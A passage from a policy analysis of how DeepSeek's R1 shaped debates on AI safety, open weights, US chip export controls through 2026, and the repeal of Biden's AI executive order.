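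In November 2024, Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, warned of a "suicide race" between the United States and China (Davies, 2024, *Elon Musk could calm the AI arms race*). At Davos, in the week of R1's release, he called for basic safety standards like those in other industries. His institute responded to DeepSeek in *The AI 'Shadow of Evil'* (2025), urging people to stop describing AI development as a race between the two countries. It wanted both to put reducing risk first, each on its own and ideally together, but did not ask for a treaty.

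Connor Leahy, who runs the AI company Conjecture, called for a global ban on developing superintelligence in his Spectator Australia op-ed *DeepSeek shows the stakes for humanity couldn’t be higher* (2025). He proposed that the United States and China monitor each other, as countries do for chemical weapons. He based his case on the simplicity of R1's training method. If other teams could copy an American advance within months, he argued, any lead was "a fleeting illusion", and North Korea could copy it too. He thought President Trump was well placed to make the deal, and counted Sacks among the people in the White House who worried about AGI. Two days earlier, though, Sacks had used DeepSeek to argue against Biden's safety order.

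Leahy's evidence also counts against his proposed ban, because the easier a method is to copy, the more teams monitors would have to watch. A ban would be easier to enforce if Amodei was right that AI beyond human ability will need millions of chips, since inspectors could look for the data centres that hold them. But then a country with more chips could also keep its lead for a while, which Leahy denied.

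Amodei replied that one law can bind all American companies, but no authority can bind both the United States and China. He thought Washington should try to cooperate anyway, and guessed that agreements might make things 10% safer. As he understood it, American officials who had raised AI safety with China had met little interest. He said only a truly convincing demonstration of danger would change that, and told the people who wanted a pause that producing one was their most important task.

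There was some evidence that Chinese companies were interested in AI safety. Shortly before R1, DeepSeek and sixteen other Chinese companies signed a set of safety commitments similar to those made by developers from several countries at a 2024 summit in Seoul. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, saw the coming Paris summit as a chance for American and Chinese companies to agree on safety and security measures. But signing is easy, and if Anthropic's test was fair, DeepSeek went on to release models that did nothing to block questions about biological weapons.

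Bengio, Tegmark and Leahy all reject the safety-as-competitiveness argument. They think trying to win makes companies careless, so a safety policy that officials justify by the race adds to the problem. They do not dispute that safety might help a country win.

### Weights that nobody can recall

Mowshowitz made the fullest case against open weights. He argued that published weights cannot be recalled and that anyone can cheaply train away their safeguards. He also noted that DeepSeek had published V3 and then turned it into R1, a reasoning model, for what he guessed was $2 million to $3 million. He concluded that releasing a base model in effect releases the reasoning version too. The much lower figure DeepSeek later published strengthens his point.

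Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thought most people had missed an even cheaper way to make a reasoning model. In *Import AI 397* (2025), he described how DeepSeek used R1 to produce 800,000 sample answers, with the reasoning behind them, and trained other companies' open models on these. The resulting models came close to OpenAI's o1-mini on competitive programming and beat it on a mathematics test. Governments that wanted to control AI would therefore have to keep such samples from leaking, as well as control chips and electricity. OpenAI had made leaks harder by hiding its models' reasoning. R1 shows its reasoning and anyone can download it, so Clark called these forms of control "moot" and the release a "one-way ratchet".

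Two days later Clark's colleague Amodei published his essay supporting export controls, and soon afterwards he told ChinaTalk that the open weights were mostly a "red herring". He cared that a Chinese company had built a strong model, and he would have written much the same essay if DeepSeek had only sold access to it. He would not want a very powerful model released or stolen, so he and Clark disagreed more about R1 than about that principle. They were also looking at different stages of training. Clark showed that the reasoning stage had become cheap for anyone with a good base model. Building that base model still took a large stock of chips, and chip controls can work at that stage.

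Mowshowitz thought that R1 meaningfully raised the risk of a catastrophe, or at least of costly trouble, but guessed that people would probably cope. He worried more about later models, since DeepSeek's stated aim was to build AGI and publish it. He knew of only one other proposed defence, in which responsible developers stay far enough ahead in ability or computing power to counter whatever others do with the weights. This would again require a lead, and the lead would have to last indefinitely. Bengio called cheap open models a "double-edged sword" in an interview for the VinFuture Prize, because wider access also makes misuse easier.

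The objection applies to open weights from any country, so it is not an argument that safety helps the United States compete. R1's popularity increased the pressure to publish weights. Third Way argued that the United States needed competitive open models of its own, because Chinese ones would strengthen authoritarian governments. Within three weeks of the release, Altman said OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" on open models and was discussing whether to publish weights.

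### Trust as an American advantage

Before R1, Raimondo and Kelly had argued that safety wins customers, and this argument fits the safety-as-competitiveness label best. Safety groups seem to have made little use of it in early 2025. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, came closest to making it. Its *A 'Wake-up Call' for AI* (2025) borrowed Trump's phrase and argued that DeepSeek should convince policymakers that people must be able to understand advanced AI before it is deployed.

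R1 gave the Center for AI Policy a good example. DeepSeek had rewarded the model for correct answers, whether or not people could follow its reasoning. Safety researchers wanted companies to keep that reasoning readable, according to Transformer, so that people could check how a model reached its answer. An American company could advertise a model that customers can check, and contrast it with one that censors its answers and has weak safeguards. But the Center's case for transparency would be just as strong if customers didn't care about it.

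Third Way replied that R1 performed too well for developers around the world to reject it just because it followed Chinese censorship rules. Third Way also expected support for guardrails to fall as the rivalry grew. Three weeks after the release, neither side had much evidence about what customers would do. The argument that safety helps the United States compete is also awkward for people whose first concern is safety. Amodei said he would be happy for DeepSeek to copy Anthropic's safety methods. That would make the world safer but shrink the American advantage.

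### How much time a lead buys

If American developers stopped for six months to work on safety while Chinese developers continued at the same speed, the American lead would shrink by six months.

| Estimate of the American lead | Months | Left after a six-month pause |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei's target | 24 | 18 |
| V3 against similar American models, as Amodei judged it | 7 to 10 | 1 to 4 |
| R1 against the preview of o1 | About 4 | About −2 |

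The last row probably understates the lead, since Mowshowitz thought R1 was not really as good as o1. Chinese developers would probably also have slowed down without new American models to learn from. Even so, the pause would have used up most or all of the lead that existed when Amodei proposed it.

Giving up the lead might not gain any time either. If American developers stopped alone, DeepSeek or another company would reach the same point some months later, perhaps with fewer safeguards. Gaining time would require the others to stop too, which is why Leahy asked for a treaty rather than a unilateral American halt. Bengio has since taken a similar view. He told Fortune (2026) that Chinese models were about six months behind, that this gap did little to reduce the risk, and that any meaningful global response had to include an agreement with China.

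Seeking a lead and seeking an agreement are more compatible than the two camps made them sound. Amodei expected the world to need international rules in the long run, and wanted the United States to negotiate them from a position of strength. Matt Sheehan and Scott Singer, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, wanted Washington to do everything it could to stay ahead and also to prepare limited exchanges with China on keeping advanced AI under human control. The main question is when to negotiate. Waiting improves America's bargaining position if its lead will grow, but otherwise it only gives both sides more months to build stronger models.

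R1 seems to have changed few minds about this. Amodei said he had long wanted the United States to stay ahead, and Tegmark had opposed the race before most Americans had heard of DeepSeek. Mowshowitz admitted that his short-term plan had barely changed, and told readers to be suspicious of anyone who responds to news by saying "now more than ever". His first domestic priority was still for the government to know what the largest developers were training. By several accounts, Trump had just ended the rule that required them to report it.

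## Did R1 lead to tighter chip controls?

Safety advocates disagreed about whether a longer American lead would help, but limits on chip sales, the main policy meant to provide one, had support from both parties in Congress. Supporters of the limits quickly cited DeepSeek. On 29 January 2025, two days after the market fell, Howard Lutnick told senators that Nvidia's chips drove DeepSeek's model and that the company had found ways around the controls. Lutnick was Trump's nominee to lead the Commerce Department, which decides which chips American companies may sell to China. He promised a "very strong" response, according to Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick Vows Stronger Curbs, Saying DeepSeek Isn’t ‘Above Board’* (2025).

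The Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren and the Republican senator Josh Hawley then wrote to Lutnick. Warren and Hawley (2025) called DeepSeek "an export control failure" and blamed lobbying by Nvidia and other chipmakers, which they said had delayed a fix for the H800 loophole by more than a year. They asked Lutnick to strengthen the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden plan to license exports of AI chips worldwide. They also asked him to restrict the H20, crack down on smuggling, and put the Chinese memory maker CXMT on the Entity List, the department's list of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive US technology.

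Under Lutnick, the Commerce Department dropped the Diffusion Rule and restricted the H20 for only three months. It did not act against chip rentals, the largest remaining loophole, until November 2026.

| Date | Decision | Effect on Chinese access to US chips |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Licence requirement for the H20 | Tighter |
| May 2025 | Withdrawal of the Diffusion Rule | Looser, mainly through other countries |
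| July 2025 | Return of H20 sales | Looser |
| August 2025 | Government to receive 15% of H20 revenue from China | Sales stay open, at a price |
| December 2025 | Permission for H200 sales, for 25% of the revenue | Looser |
| November 2026 | Licence requirement for large chip rentals to Chinese companies | Tighter |

### The H20 licence of April 2025

The H20 was an obvious target before R1. In December 2024 the Biden administration banned exports to China of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor, but it left Nvidia free to sell the H20, which contains a lot of this memory. In a letter from the Senate Banking Committee (2025), Warren, its senior Democrat, wrote that Biden's officials "did not finish the job".

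R1 made closing the gap more urgent because it increased demand for the H20, which is well suited to running reasoning models. Nellis and Freifeld reported in *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China* that Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance had ordered more H20s to meet demand for DeepSeek's cheap models. Warren cited industry reports of at least $16 billion in orders, or more than a million chips.

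On 9 April National Public Radio reported that the administration had backed off restricting H20 exports to China after Jensen Huang attended a dinner at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida club, and promised more American data centres. But according to Nvidia, the government told the company that same day that these exports would need a licence. On 14 April the government added that the requirement would last indefinitely. Warren's letter protesting against the pause is dated 15 April, the day Nvidia announced the restriction and a $5.5 billion charge.

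The government's reason, according to Nvidia, was that Chinese buyers might use the chips in a supercomputer. Washington had restricted sales of chips for Chinese supercomputers since 2022, so this concern predated R1. The Institute for Progress, which argued for the restriction that day, did cite DeepSeek, claiming that the machine that trained V3 probably broke the supercomputer rules. The Commerce Department's spokesperson mentioned only the president's directive to protect national and economic security.

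R1 probably led the United States to require a licence for H20 exports sooner than it otherwise would have. The official responsible had cited DeepSeek when he promised stronger controls, though his department did not cite it when it imposed the requirement in April. The memory ban and the supercomputer rules explain why officials would have wanted to restrict the chip anyway, but R1 better explains the timing, because the surge in orders that alarmed Congress came largely from DeepSeek's success. The case that R1 caused any of the later decisions is weaker.

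Even Lutnick's lesson from DeepSeek was more about tariffs than chips. He told his confirmation hearing that export controls without tariffs behind them were like "whack-a-mole", according to the Washington Examiner's *Takeaways from Lutnick confirmation hearing for commerce secretary*. Trump had been threatening tariffs on Taiwanese chips that week, and DeepSeek gave Lutnick another argument for them.

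### The end of the Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration issued the Diffusion Rule in January 2025, during its last days in office. The rule would have sorted countries into tiers and limited how many advanced chips most of them could import, partly to close grey-market routes into China. Robert Trager, a governance researcher at Oxford, told Meyer a week after R1's release that Trump would probably like the rule because countries that wanted more chips would have to ask Washington, which gave him something to bargain with.

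In May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule and would write a replacement. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide to the eventual replacement, describes protests from industry and American allies at the time. Nvidia had opposed the rule from the start. This opposition is enough to explain the decision. DeepSeek doesn't help explain it, because the people who cited DeepSeek wanted a stronger rule.

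The replacement took eighteen months, and in the meantime Chinese companies rented time on chips they couldn't buy. A regulation of October 2023 had banned exporting advanced chips to other countries "for an entity" with headquarters in China, but it did not mention companies that only rented time on the chips. The Diffusion Rule's withdrawal left it unclear whether renting was allowed. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), demand moved to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand, where data centres bought the chips and sold their computing power to Chinese customers. The withdrawal therefore widened a route that officials should have closed under the export-control reading of R1.

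### The H20 returns

In July 2025 the administration told Nvidia it could sell the H20 to China again. Becher (2025), in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, called this a quiet reversal of the halt on sales three months earlier. Later that month, in its AI Action Plan, the administration promised stricter enforcement of chip controls.

Trade talks are the most likely explanation for the decision to allow H20 sales to China again. China had restricted exports of rare-earth magnets, which American manufacturers need, and Lutnick said publicly that the return of the H20 was part of the deal on magnets. The administration had not set out the terms for Congress. Senator Shaheen (2025), the senior Democrat on the Foreign Relations Committee, asked Lutnick what the United States had sought and received for relaxing the controls, and what would prevent the chips from helping China's military.

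In August Trump confirmed that Nvidia and AMD would pay the government 15% of their revenue from these sales in return for licences. This weakened the security argument, since the payments would not make the chips any less dangerous. It also gave the government a financial reason to keep sales going. The deal raised little money because Chinese regulators questioned the H20's security and discouraged companies from buying it.

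Opponents of resuming H20 sales to China cited R1, though supporters could argue for the sales without it. The opponents had a good case, because DeepSeek's models and the models that imitated them had made the H20 valuable to Chinese companies.

### Permission for the H200

In December 2025 the administration went further and agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The government was to receive 25% of the revenue. By the Commerce Department's measure, the H200 calculates as fast as the banned H100. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Huang had lobbied for the decision for months.

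DeepSeek again appeared mainly in the objections. In late January 2026 the House Select Committee on China (2026) wrote to Lutnick about technical help that Nvidia had given DeepSeek. The committee accepted that there had been no public sign at the time that DeepSeek was a military contractor, and that Nvidia had treated it as an ordinary customer. It argued that chip sellers can't always tell who their customers will turn out to be.

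Chinese customers gave feedback on the conditions of sale. Tim Teter, a lawyer for Nvidia, told members of Congress in December 2026 that the Commerce Department had shared its proposed conditions with the company early that year. The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback* (2026), which relies on a House committee's summary of his testimony, reports that Nvidia passed the proposal to Alibaba, ByteDance and perhaps others. Teter then joined a call with government agencies to explain the Chinese companies' position. It is unclear whether the department adopted any changes they suggested.

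Licensing records that the House Foreign Affairs Committee published in November 2026 show how large the sales could have been. By 11 May the department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. That is more than seventeen times the 50,000 chips that DeepSeek reportedly had when it released R1, and close to the million that Amodei had argued smugglers could not move into China.

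Lau and colleagues report that none of the approved chips had shipped by May and that Nvidia later halted H200 shipments to China. Nvidia's revenue from Chinese data centres was close to zero by August. Beijing had in effect blocked imports of the H200, so American policy had little to do with the low number that arrived. Some H200s reached China by other routes. Reuters reported that a US-blacklisted university with close ties to the Chinese military bought H200s in October.

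### The case for selling

The administration also had a strategic argument for selling chips. In July 2025 Lutnick told CNBC that Washington wanted Chinese developers hooked on American technology, and that the H20 was only the fourth-best chip America had. Huang makes the same case more fully. He argues that if Nvidia cannot sell in China, Huawei gets a home market without its strongest competitor, and can use the revenue to improve its chips and eventually sell them elsewhere. If Chinese developers build their software around Nvidia's chips, they will find it hard to switch, and Washington can decide how good those chips are.

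The argument for selling chips to China, like the argument for controls, is about American competitiveness. Supporters of controls measure American success by the gap between the best American and Chinese models, while supporters of sales measure it by whose technology the world uses, much as Horowitz judged V4 by how many people adopted it. By the second measure, R1 was a different kind of warning, because a Chinese company had become popular worldwide with a model it trained on Nvidia's chips, and the next popular model might run on Huawei's.

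The effect of selling Nvidia chips to China depends on whether they replace Huawei chips or add to them. When a Chinese buyer chooses an Nvidia chip over a Huawei one, Huawei loses a sale and China's total computing power hardly changes. But if Huawei can already sell every chip it makes, the Nvidia chip gives Chinese developers more computing power without reducing Huawei's sales. This was closer to the situation in 2026. Huawei could not make enough chips to meet demand, so the 880,000 chips that the department had approved by May would mostly have added to China's supply. They would also have eased DeepSeek's shortage of chips for serving V4 Pro.

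The case for selling chips to China is stronger over a longer period. UBS expects Chinese suppliers to dominate their home market by 2028. If they do, Huawei will have depended on the customers it gained while Nvidia was shut out, and each year of restrictions will have helped it. The Business Times opinion article *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* broadly welcomes tighter rules but calls this the strongest argument against them.

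But American chip sales can keep China dependent only if Beijing is willing to allow them, and it wasn't. Almost no H200 sales took place after the United States permitted them. Chinese officials may have kept the H200 out partly because the United States had allowed H20 sales, banned them and allowed them again within four months, which gave Chinese customers a good reason to look for another supplier.

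Lutnick defended H20 sales on the grounds that the chip was well below America's best. But the H200 was one generation behind, and a limit that rises whenever Nvidia asks for more does not protect America's lead. Amodei's plan to use part of that lead for safety work would also have to give way, since the administration was offering to sell chips that would shrink the lead.

Chinese companies continued to depend on American chips, mostly through rentals and smuggling. The researcher Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, claimed on X in November 2026 that DeepSeek, Moonshot and two other Chinese companies had trained their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwells, which the United States bars from China. Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* reported his claim. The claim fits what American officials had alleged about V4, but a post on X is weak evidence. If it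 is true, the companies still depended on American chips despite the ban, which undercuts the idea that only legal sales can keep them dependent.

### The remote-access rule of November 2026

On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department published the replacement for the Diffusion Rule. It took effect three days later. Exporters now need a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre anywhere in the world will use them to provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China. The same condition applies to companies with headquarters or a parent company in Macau or about twenty other countries.

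The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, the government's measure of a chip's computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a calculation that this equals about 750 H100s or H200s, or 16,000 units each. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, which calculate at the same speed as the H100:

2,048 chips × 16,000 = 32.8 million

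A Chinese company that rented a cluster like V3's would therefore be at 2.7 times the limit, but it would stay under the limit if it rented 700 such chips from each of several unconnected data centres. The department counts linked data centres together to make this harder, and sellers must check who owns their customers.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which the department considers likely transit points for smuggling. American companies operating there are exempt if their suppliers file reports. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have until mid-February 2027 to obtain a licence. The rule does not cover systems that recommend products or posts.

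Officials were working on the rule before the Nvidia scandal, but the scandal probably explains why they finished it in November. In August, Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers* reported that officials might share a cut-down Diffusion Rule with industry as soon as September. On 29 October The New York Times reported that American intelligence officials considered Alice Huang, a former executive at Megaspeed, to be a Chinese asset with close ties to Jensen Huang. Megaspeed was already suspected of diverting Nvidia chips. Jensen Huang acknowledged an affair with her and resigned on 12 November. Nvidia's board reinstated him eleven days later, after Trump lobbied its directors. China denies that Alice Huang is a spy, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

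The scandal drew attention to the Commerce Department's slow handling of Megaspeed. The department had opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for records in May 2025, but the case passed to the Justice Department late that year, after Nvidia's lawyers contacted the investigators. Commerce maintains that it followed proper procedure. It put Megaspeed on the Entity List on 23 November 2026, a week after issuing the new rule. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* had suggested beforehand that the rule could help the department answer its critics.

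The department seems to have been reluctant to issue the rule. A press release from its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said in Stan's *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026) that he had never seen such a thing. In *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), WilmerHale interprets the wording as a sign that agencies disagreed about whether to issue the rule.

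The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) notes that the rule appeared on the day Trump left for Asia, where he expected to meet Xi Jinping during a fragile trade truce. The administration had relaxed the H20 restriction when it wanted a deal with China. This time it tightened a control even though the coming summit was a reason to wait, which suggests that pressure at home had become stronger than the desire for a deal.

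R1 had little to do with this rule, which came out 22 months after the model. BIS did not name DeepSeek in its press release. The rule was meant to close a gap the Commerce Department had left open in May 2025, and a newer Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, had already renewed concern about Chinese AI in July.

The rule may not survive a legal challenge intact. BIS had advised that its export rules did not cover renting out computing power, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. It had also supported a bill to give it authority over such rentals. It now claims that the 2023 regulation covered them all along. Data-centre owners who relied on the earlier advice have an obvious objection, though Congress could largely remove it for future rentals by passing a new law.

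### Congress

In January 2025 members of Congress from both parties described DeepSeek as an emergency. Chuck Schumer, the Senate's Democratic leader, called it a wake-up call that "Congress desperately needs". But *DeepSeek’s Rise Creates Urgency and Uncertainty for President Trump’s AI Agenda*, a review of the reaction by the law firm Mintz, found no sign that Congress would speed up new AI legislation, and Congress did not do so.

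The first serious attempt at tighter controls failed in 2025. The GAIN AI Act would have made chipmakers offer scarce chips to American buyers first, and its supporters tried to attach it to the annual defence bill. After Huang met Trump, the final bill left it out. Weeks later the administration approved sales of the H200 to China. This sequence suggests, but does not prove, that lobbying worked.

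Four main proposals were before Congress at the end of 2026:

| Bill | What it would do |
|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Let Congress block licences for advanced chips; a revised version would also ban sales of the best chips to China, and remote access to them, permanently |
| Chip Security Act | Make chipmakers track the location of advanced chips and report suspected diversion |
| MATCH Act | Press allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to stop selling and servicing chip-making equipment for China |
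| Remote Access Security Act | Give the Commerce Department clear authority over chip rentals |

The House had passed the remote-access bill, but none of the four had become law by 3 December 2026, and supporters were again trying to add them to the defence bill. *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026) reported that the AI OVERWATCH Act had entered that bill in July and that Nvidia and AMD were lobbying the White House to remove or soften it. Under current law the Commerce Department can approve or block chip sales without asking Congress. The OVERWATCH Act would end that freedom. It matters more for the future than any single ban because, had it been in force, the July and December 2025 decisions could not have gone ahead over the objections of Congress.

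The prospects for tighter controls improved because of Nvidia's troubles. On 1 December Huang told lawmakers in a closed session of nearly twelve hours that Nvidia had never knowingly sold restricted chips to customers who would divert them. According to Representative Gregory Meeks, he conceded that some had reached China anyway. In NPR's *Why Nvidia's AI chips matter to China's military, according to an expert* (2026), Gregory Allen, a technology analyst who formerly worked at the Pentagon, said that the diverted chips were worth billions of dollars and that some had gone to military AI researchers. He recalled that when he asked Nvidia's export-control executives in 2025 about published reports of smuggling methods, they admitted they hadn't read them.

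Republican and Democratic leaders in the House supported adding chip restrictions to the final bill. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* reported that Nvidia had softened its position, promising to make some foreign cloud companies verify where its chips are and signalling that it could accept government limits. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a group that campaigns for AI safety, put the chance of at least a couple of the measures passing at up to 65%. In the same article, Darrell West of Brookings said he thought Trump would have to sign a defence bill that contained them because he wanted the military spending.

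Democrats won both chambers in the November elections and take control in January 2027. Republican leaders who want to write the restrictions on their own terms have until the end of December. Schumer has promised that Democrats, once in control, will investigate Nvidia and the administration's handling of chip sales.

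## Did R1 lead to lighter rules for American developers?

People who took R1 as a reason to remove safety rules had an easier time in 2025 than supporters of tighter chip controls, because the White House already agreed with them, while the supporters of controls had to persuade a reluctant administration. On 27 January 2025, as Nvidia's shares fell, David Sacks posted on X that R1 showed the AI race would be "very competitive" and that Trump had been right to rescind Biden's executive order on AI safety. According to Fox Business' *Trump crypto czar praises ending of Biden-era executive order*, he wrote that the order had "hamstrung" American companies and that its drafters had ignored whether China would follow suit, to which he answered "Obviously not."

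Sacks claimed that Biden's order had held American companies back and that Chinese companies worked under lighter rules. DeepSeek's success is weak evidence that the order was a mistake unless both claims are true.

### The accelerationists' case

Marc Andreessen's one-sentence "Sputnik moment" post did not mention regulation, but his views on it were well known. In a 2023 essay, *Why AI Will Save the World*, he had argued that the greatest risk from AI was that China would come to dominate it, and that American companies should therefore build it as fast as they could. He had been making this argument for a year and a half when R1 gave him a vivid example.

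The comparison with Sputnik is awkward for someone who wants less government. After the Soviet launch, Washington founded NASA and spent heavily on research and science teaching. Alex Rampell, a partner at Andreessen's venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, described the American response as "an expensive crash program" in an essay published four days after the market fell. A government can spend more and regulate less, but Sputnik is a precedent only for more spending.

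Trump's "wake-up call" remark was even vaguer. He wanted American companies to concentrate on winning, and Meyer reported that he also called DeepSeek's methods good "because you don't have to spend as much money". Alexandr Wang, who ran the American company Scale AI, had used the phrase "wake-up call" that weekend to argue that the United States should "race faster" and tighten chip controls.

Rampell (2025), in *Why DeepSeek Is a Gift to the American People*, made the fullest case for treating DeepSeek's success as a reason to deregulate. He accused Biden of trying to cap computing power at an arbitrary threshold, bar open-source models as a security threat, and let the largest companies capture their regulators. He wrote that the administration "ended up just limiting America's lead". He called DeepSeek a gift because it might push American policy towards open models and light regulation.

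His best point was that an American ban on open weights would mostly hurt American developers if good weights were going to be available anyway. Opponents of releasing American weights had worried that Chinese companies would copy them, but DeepSeek had now published a model that American companies wanted to copy. Safety advocates such as Mowshowitz could reply that R1 did not make open weights any safer, but they could no longer claim that American restraint would keep strong weights off the internet.

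Rampell's firm stood to gain from the policies he wanted because it invests in start-ups that build products on other companies' models, and cheap open models lower those start-ups' costs. He named two of the start-ups, Hippocratic AI and Eve, in the essay.

### What Biden's order required

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Most of it told federal agencies to write guidance and reports. The part that bound developers rested on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the president demand information from industry. A company developing a sufficiently large general-purpose model had to tell the Commerce Department about:

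- its training plans, and how it protected the training process from sophisticated attackers
- who held the model's weights, and how they guarded them
- the results of its safety tests, including tests of whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon, find and exploit software flaws, or influence events, and whether it could copy itself

The duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, until the department set a different limit. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the limit was a thousand times lower. Owners of computing clusters capable of 10^20 operations a second also had to report them.

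V3 was far below the main limit. An H800 can perform at most about 2 × 10^15 operations a second at the low numerical precision that DeepSeek used for much of the training. The final run took 2.788 million chip-hours:

2.788 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 × 10^15 operations ≈ 2 × 10^25

The upper bound for V3's training computation is a fifth of the limit, and the true figure is lower because chips never run at full speed for two months. R1's additional training adds about 5%. DeepSeek's cluster of 2,048 chips had about 4% of the capacity that would have triggered a report. Under these rules, an American company could therefore have trained both models without reporting anything to the government. Outside estimates of the computation used to train OpenAI's GPT-4, the leading American model when Biden signed the order, are about the same as V3's upper bound.

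The Commerce Department had only begun to enforce the reporting duty when Trump took office. On 26 January 2024, it sent a compulsory survey to companies it believed were developing such models. That September, it published a proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024) for a permanent system, under which companies would report every quarter on what they had done and what they planned for the next six months. The department would then send follow-up questions, according to the law firm Akin Gump's summary, *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024). The department never finalized the rule.

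The reporting section required companies to report the results of their tests but did not allow the government to delay or block a release. Neither Sacks's post nor Rampell's essay named a model that the order had delayed. While the order was in force, OpenAI released GPT-4o and o1, and Meta published the weights of Llama 3.1 405B.

Rampell's charges do not fit the text of Biden's order well. Crossing the threshold required a report but did not limit how much computing power anyone could use. Biden asked the Commerce Department to study open-weight models but did not bar them, and in July 2024 one of its agencies advised against restricting them for the time being. The charge of regulatory capture is also hard to support, because the reporting requirement fell on the largest companies and spared small ones.

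A stronger version of the complaint is that companies could reasonably have expected stricter rules to follow, which can discourage investment before any rule exists. The department could change the threshold at any time, and its testing guidance might have become a requirement. But American companies sharply increased their spending on AI in 2024, so any discouraging effect of the order was small.

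The Commerce Department also linked safety to competitiveness when it justified the rule. It wrote that American defence companies would need to build advanced AI into their products to stay competitive with foreign ones. It argued that the government could not rely on these models where there was little room for error unless it knew how developers had tested and secured them. Officials had a legal reason to make this argument, because the Defense Production Act covers the strength of the defence industry, not AI safety in general. The argument is still reasonable, and a version of it reappeared under Trump.

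R1 exposed a different weakness in the order. A threshold based on computing power works only if dangerous models take a lot of it to train. DeepSeek had come close to o1 with a fraction of 10^26 operations, so a developer could build a similarly capable model without having to report it. This suggests that the order covered too little, the opposite of what Sacks concluded.

### China's rules

Sacks was wrong to imply that China left its AI companies alone. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to follow national rules on what their systems produce, including a requirement that answers reflect "core socialist values". Services that could influence public opinion must also pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration, the country's internet regulator. About 300 services had registered by the end of 2024.

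China's rules are stricter than Biden's were in one respect, because a Chinese company may need to satisfy the regulator before it launches a chatbot, while an American company only had to file reports. Rampell complained of "Chinese regulatory overreach" and claimed, without giving a source, that the number of start-ups founded in China each year had fallen from 51,302 in 2018 to around 260 by 2024. If he was right, DeepSeek succeeded despite heavy regulation. His essay and Sacks's post support the same policy with opposite accounts of China.

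Sacks might answer that the Chinese rules deal with other matters. They are mainly about censorship, and they exempt research that a company does not offer to the public. They did not require DeepSeek to report its training plans or prevent it from releasing models that, by Anthropic's account, gave out information about biological weapons. Chinese companies may well have spent less on the safety work that Biden's order covered. But Sacks needed to show that American companies carried a heavier burden, and reporting on fewer than about a dozen very large projects is hard to describe as heavier than registering before launch.

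### A repeal that came before the shock

*House Document 119-28* (2025), the White House's formal notice to Congress, confirms that Trump revoked Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025, the day DeepSeek released R1. He had promised the repeal during the campaign and revoked dozens of Biden's other orders at the same time, so R1 cannot have caused the decision.

Three days later he signed a replacement, which the White House published as *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It told Sacks and two other advisers to find every action agencies had taken under Biden's order and to suspend or rescind those that stood in the way of American "dominance" in AI. It also gave officials 180 days to write an action plan. The text mentions neither China nor DeepSeek. He signed it before the market fell and four days before Sacks's post.

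Vice President JD Vance told the AI summit in Paris on 11 February that he had come to talk about AI opportunity and not AI safety. He warned, mainly with Europe in mind, that excessive regulation could kill the industry as it was taking off. He also said that when large companies ask for safety rules, governments should consider whether the rules would benefit the public or only those companies.

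Vance did not name DeepSeek, but his audience could easily have thought of it when he warned other governments against cheap technology that authoritarian states subsidise and export. He compared this technology to surveillance cameras and 5G equipment, and said that partnering with such regimes would give them a way into a country's information systems. So about three weeks after R1's release, Vance was arguing in a single speech for lighter rules on American companies and more suspicion of Chinese ones.

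### State laws become the target

With Biden's order gone, few federal rules on AI developers were left to remove, so accelerationists turned to the states. California's legislature had passed a bill in 2024 to impose safety duties on developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. Colorado had passed a law against discrimination by automated systems, but it had not yet taken effect. When R1 appeared, the state rules that companies feared most were still proposals.

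OpenAI used DeepSeek to argue for lighter rules. In its March 2025 advice to the White House on the action plan, it wrote that DeepSeek showed that the American lead "is not wide and is narrowing". It asked for federal pre-emption, meaning that federal law would override state laws on the same subject. In return, companies would work voluntarily with a federal body that could test their models. OpenAI also asked the government to protect its right to train on copyrighted material, arguing that Chinese developers would not face copyright limits.

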